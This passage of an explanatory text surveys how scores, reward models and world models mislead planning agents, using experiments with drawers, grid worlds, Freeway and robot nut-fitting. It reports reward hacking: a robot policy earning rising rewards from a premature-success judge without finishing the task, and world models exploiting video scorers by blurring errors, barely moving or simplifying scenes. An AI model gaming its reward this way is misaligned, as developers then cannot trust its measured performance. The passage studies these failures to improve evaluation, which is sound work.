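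Training on human judgements gave an even more extreme result. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing the correct answers, and judged 97.6% of them correctly, excluding those marked "can't tell". The resulting utility model had 97% accuracy on held-back data, the highest of any they trained. When the planner searched hard using this model, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The copied policy opened it every time without any search, and so did the planner when it used the true score.

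The 55 pairs marked "can't tell" seem to explain the failure. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in the correct order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. When they left out those 55 pairs, it never did. The planner mostly chooses between similar plans, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest, which an accuracy figure that ignores ties leaves out.

World models can also do well on every standard test and still be useless for planning. Li and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal square in a small grid of rooms. Each recording ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started there. The world model located every other square almost perfectly but placed the goal more than ten squares from its true position. The model therefore never predicted that a plan would end at the goal, and planning success was 0.00.

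The researchers then let the data-collecting agent walk through the goal without ending the recording. Planning success rose to 1.00 in every run, while the usual measures of prediction stayed the same. A builder can avoid this failure by checking that the training states include the goal.

In another experiment, on the Atari game *Freeway*, they saved several versions of a world model during training and kept the one with the lowest prediction error. In 17 of 36 runs, that version predicted almost the same result whatever the agent did. Traffic dominated the picture, so the model could predict most of it without using the agent's action. A planner can't choose between actions if their predicted results are identical, so it's worth checking directly whether the model's predictions change with the action.

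The score can improve throughout training while the agent fails. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model (which takes in images and text) to judge whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. A second system learned to control the robot using these judgments as rewards. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The vision-language model often labeled the task complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

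Gumbsch and colleagues recommend measuring the two kinds of mistake separately. They used three to ten demonstrations to rewrite the model's instructions, and rated each version by

share of failures recognized + 0.01 × share of successes recognized.

This scoring rule heavily penalizes false successes, which an agent will learn to repeat. A model that always answers "no" therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The procedure was run several times from different starting points to avoid such useless solutions. The new instructions led to better robot policies in the experiments.

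A world model can exploit a score as well, if its developers train it to produce videos that score well. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, did this with two general-purpose scorers of video quality. The rewards hardly changed and the videos hardly improved, but some videos scored well for the wrong reasons:

| What the video did | Example score |
|---|---|
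| Hid physical mistakes behind blur, shadows or objects | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality |
| Moved very little, so that less could go wrong | 2.76 out of 5 for following the instruction |
| Simplified the background | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality |
| Appeared to follow the instruction but broke physical laws | 3.0 out of 5 for physics |

Their alternative scorer describes the video before it receives the instruction, so that the instruction is less likely to bias the description. It then gives separate marks for task completion, physical plausibility and picture quality. A clear and physically plausible video of a failed task would earn 0.3 out of 1 from the weighted marks, but a final rule sets the total to zero if the task failed. The greenhouse's builder could use a similar rule to stop low fuel costs from making up for dead plants. The researchers improved the scorer by repeatedly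 testing it on the same 180 videos, so its results on those videos don't show how well it handles new ones.

An agent can succeed often even if its score ranks plans poorly. Zhang and Li found that after a full search, the candidate with the highest score succeeded about as often as a random one from the same final group. The search had already narrowed the group to decent plans, and replanning corrected many of the remaining mistakes. With a smaller search on a maze task, choosing correctly among the candidates would have raised the success rate of a single plan from 62% to 90%. Replanning has less chance to help over a longer horizon if the mistakes are hard to reverse.

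### Futures that have no correct label

All these tests compare a score with a right answer. Nobody can supply a right answer for a future that nobody has seen, such as the state of the greenhouse's soil after thirty years of a new fertilizer, so the builder has to use a substitute.

One test is a shorter task of the same kind, such as assessing the soil after one season. Short tasks can reveal that an agent is already failing, but success on them doesn't show that longer plans will work. In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiment with a perfect simulator, a test with targets five steps away would not have revealed the failures at twenty. Short tests can also make systems look more alike than they are. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, the gap between the leading models was 2.0 points over short runs and 9.3 points over long ones.

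Historical cases let the builder test the utility model on real long-term outcomes. The builder can give the agent a greenhouse's records up to 1996, ask it to predict and score the following thirty years, and compare the scores with the judgement of people who know what happened. The builder has to keep those thirty years out of the training data, or the world model may reproduce memorized outcomes instead of predicting them.

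The records also contain only the results of what people did. If the agent prefers a plan that nobody tried, the records have no outcome for it. Zhu and colleagues found the same gap in an agent's own logs. Past cases are least informative about technologies and conditions that didn't exist then, which are the ones a capable agent is most likely to create.

The builder can also ask several independent judges to rate the same imagined future. Disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one judge is wrong or that they want different things. Agreement is much weaker evidence. Bakshi and Bose's two judges agreed on all 73 drawer comparisons that both decided, and utility models trained on their judgements still kept the drawer shut.

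A judge who didn't supply the training labels is more useful for testing the utility model. Bakshi and Bose had two judges each compare 100 pairs of the planner's candidates and used the results to decide how hard the planner should search. When they used the judge whose labels had trained the model, the planner relied too heavily on the scores and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With the other judge, it hardly searched and succeeded in all ten.

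Independence is difficult to establish, however. If three growers each have a 20% chance of missing a hidden problem with the soil, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they all learned from the same textbook that leaves out the problem, they may all miss it, and adding more growers with the same training won't help.
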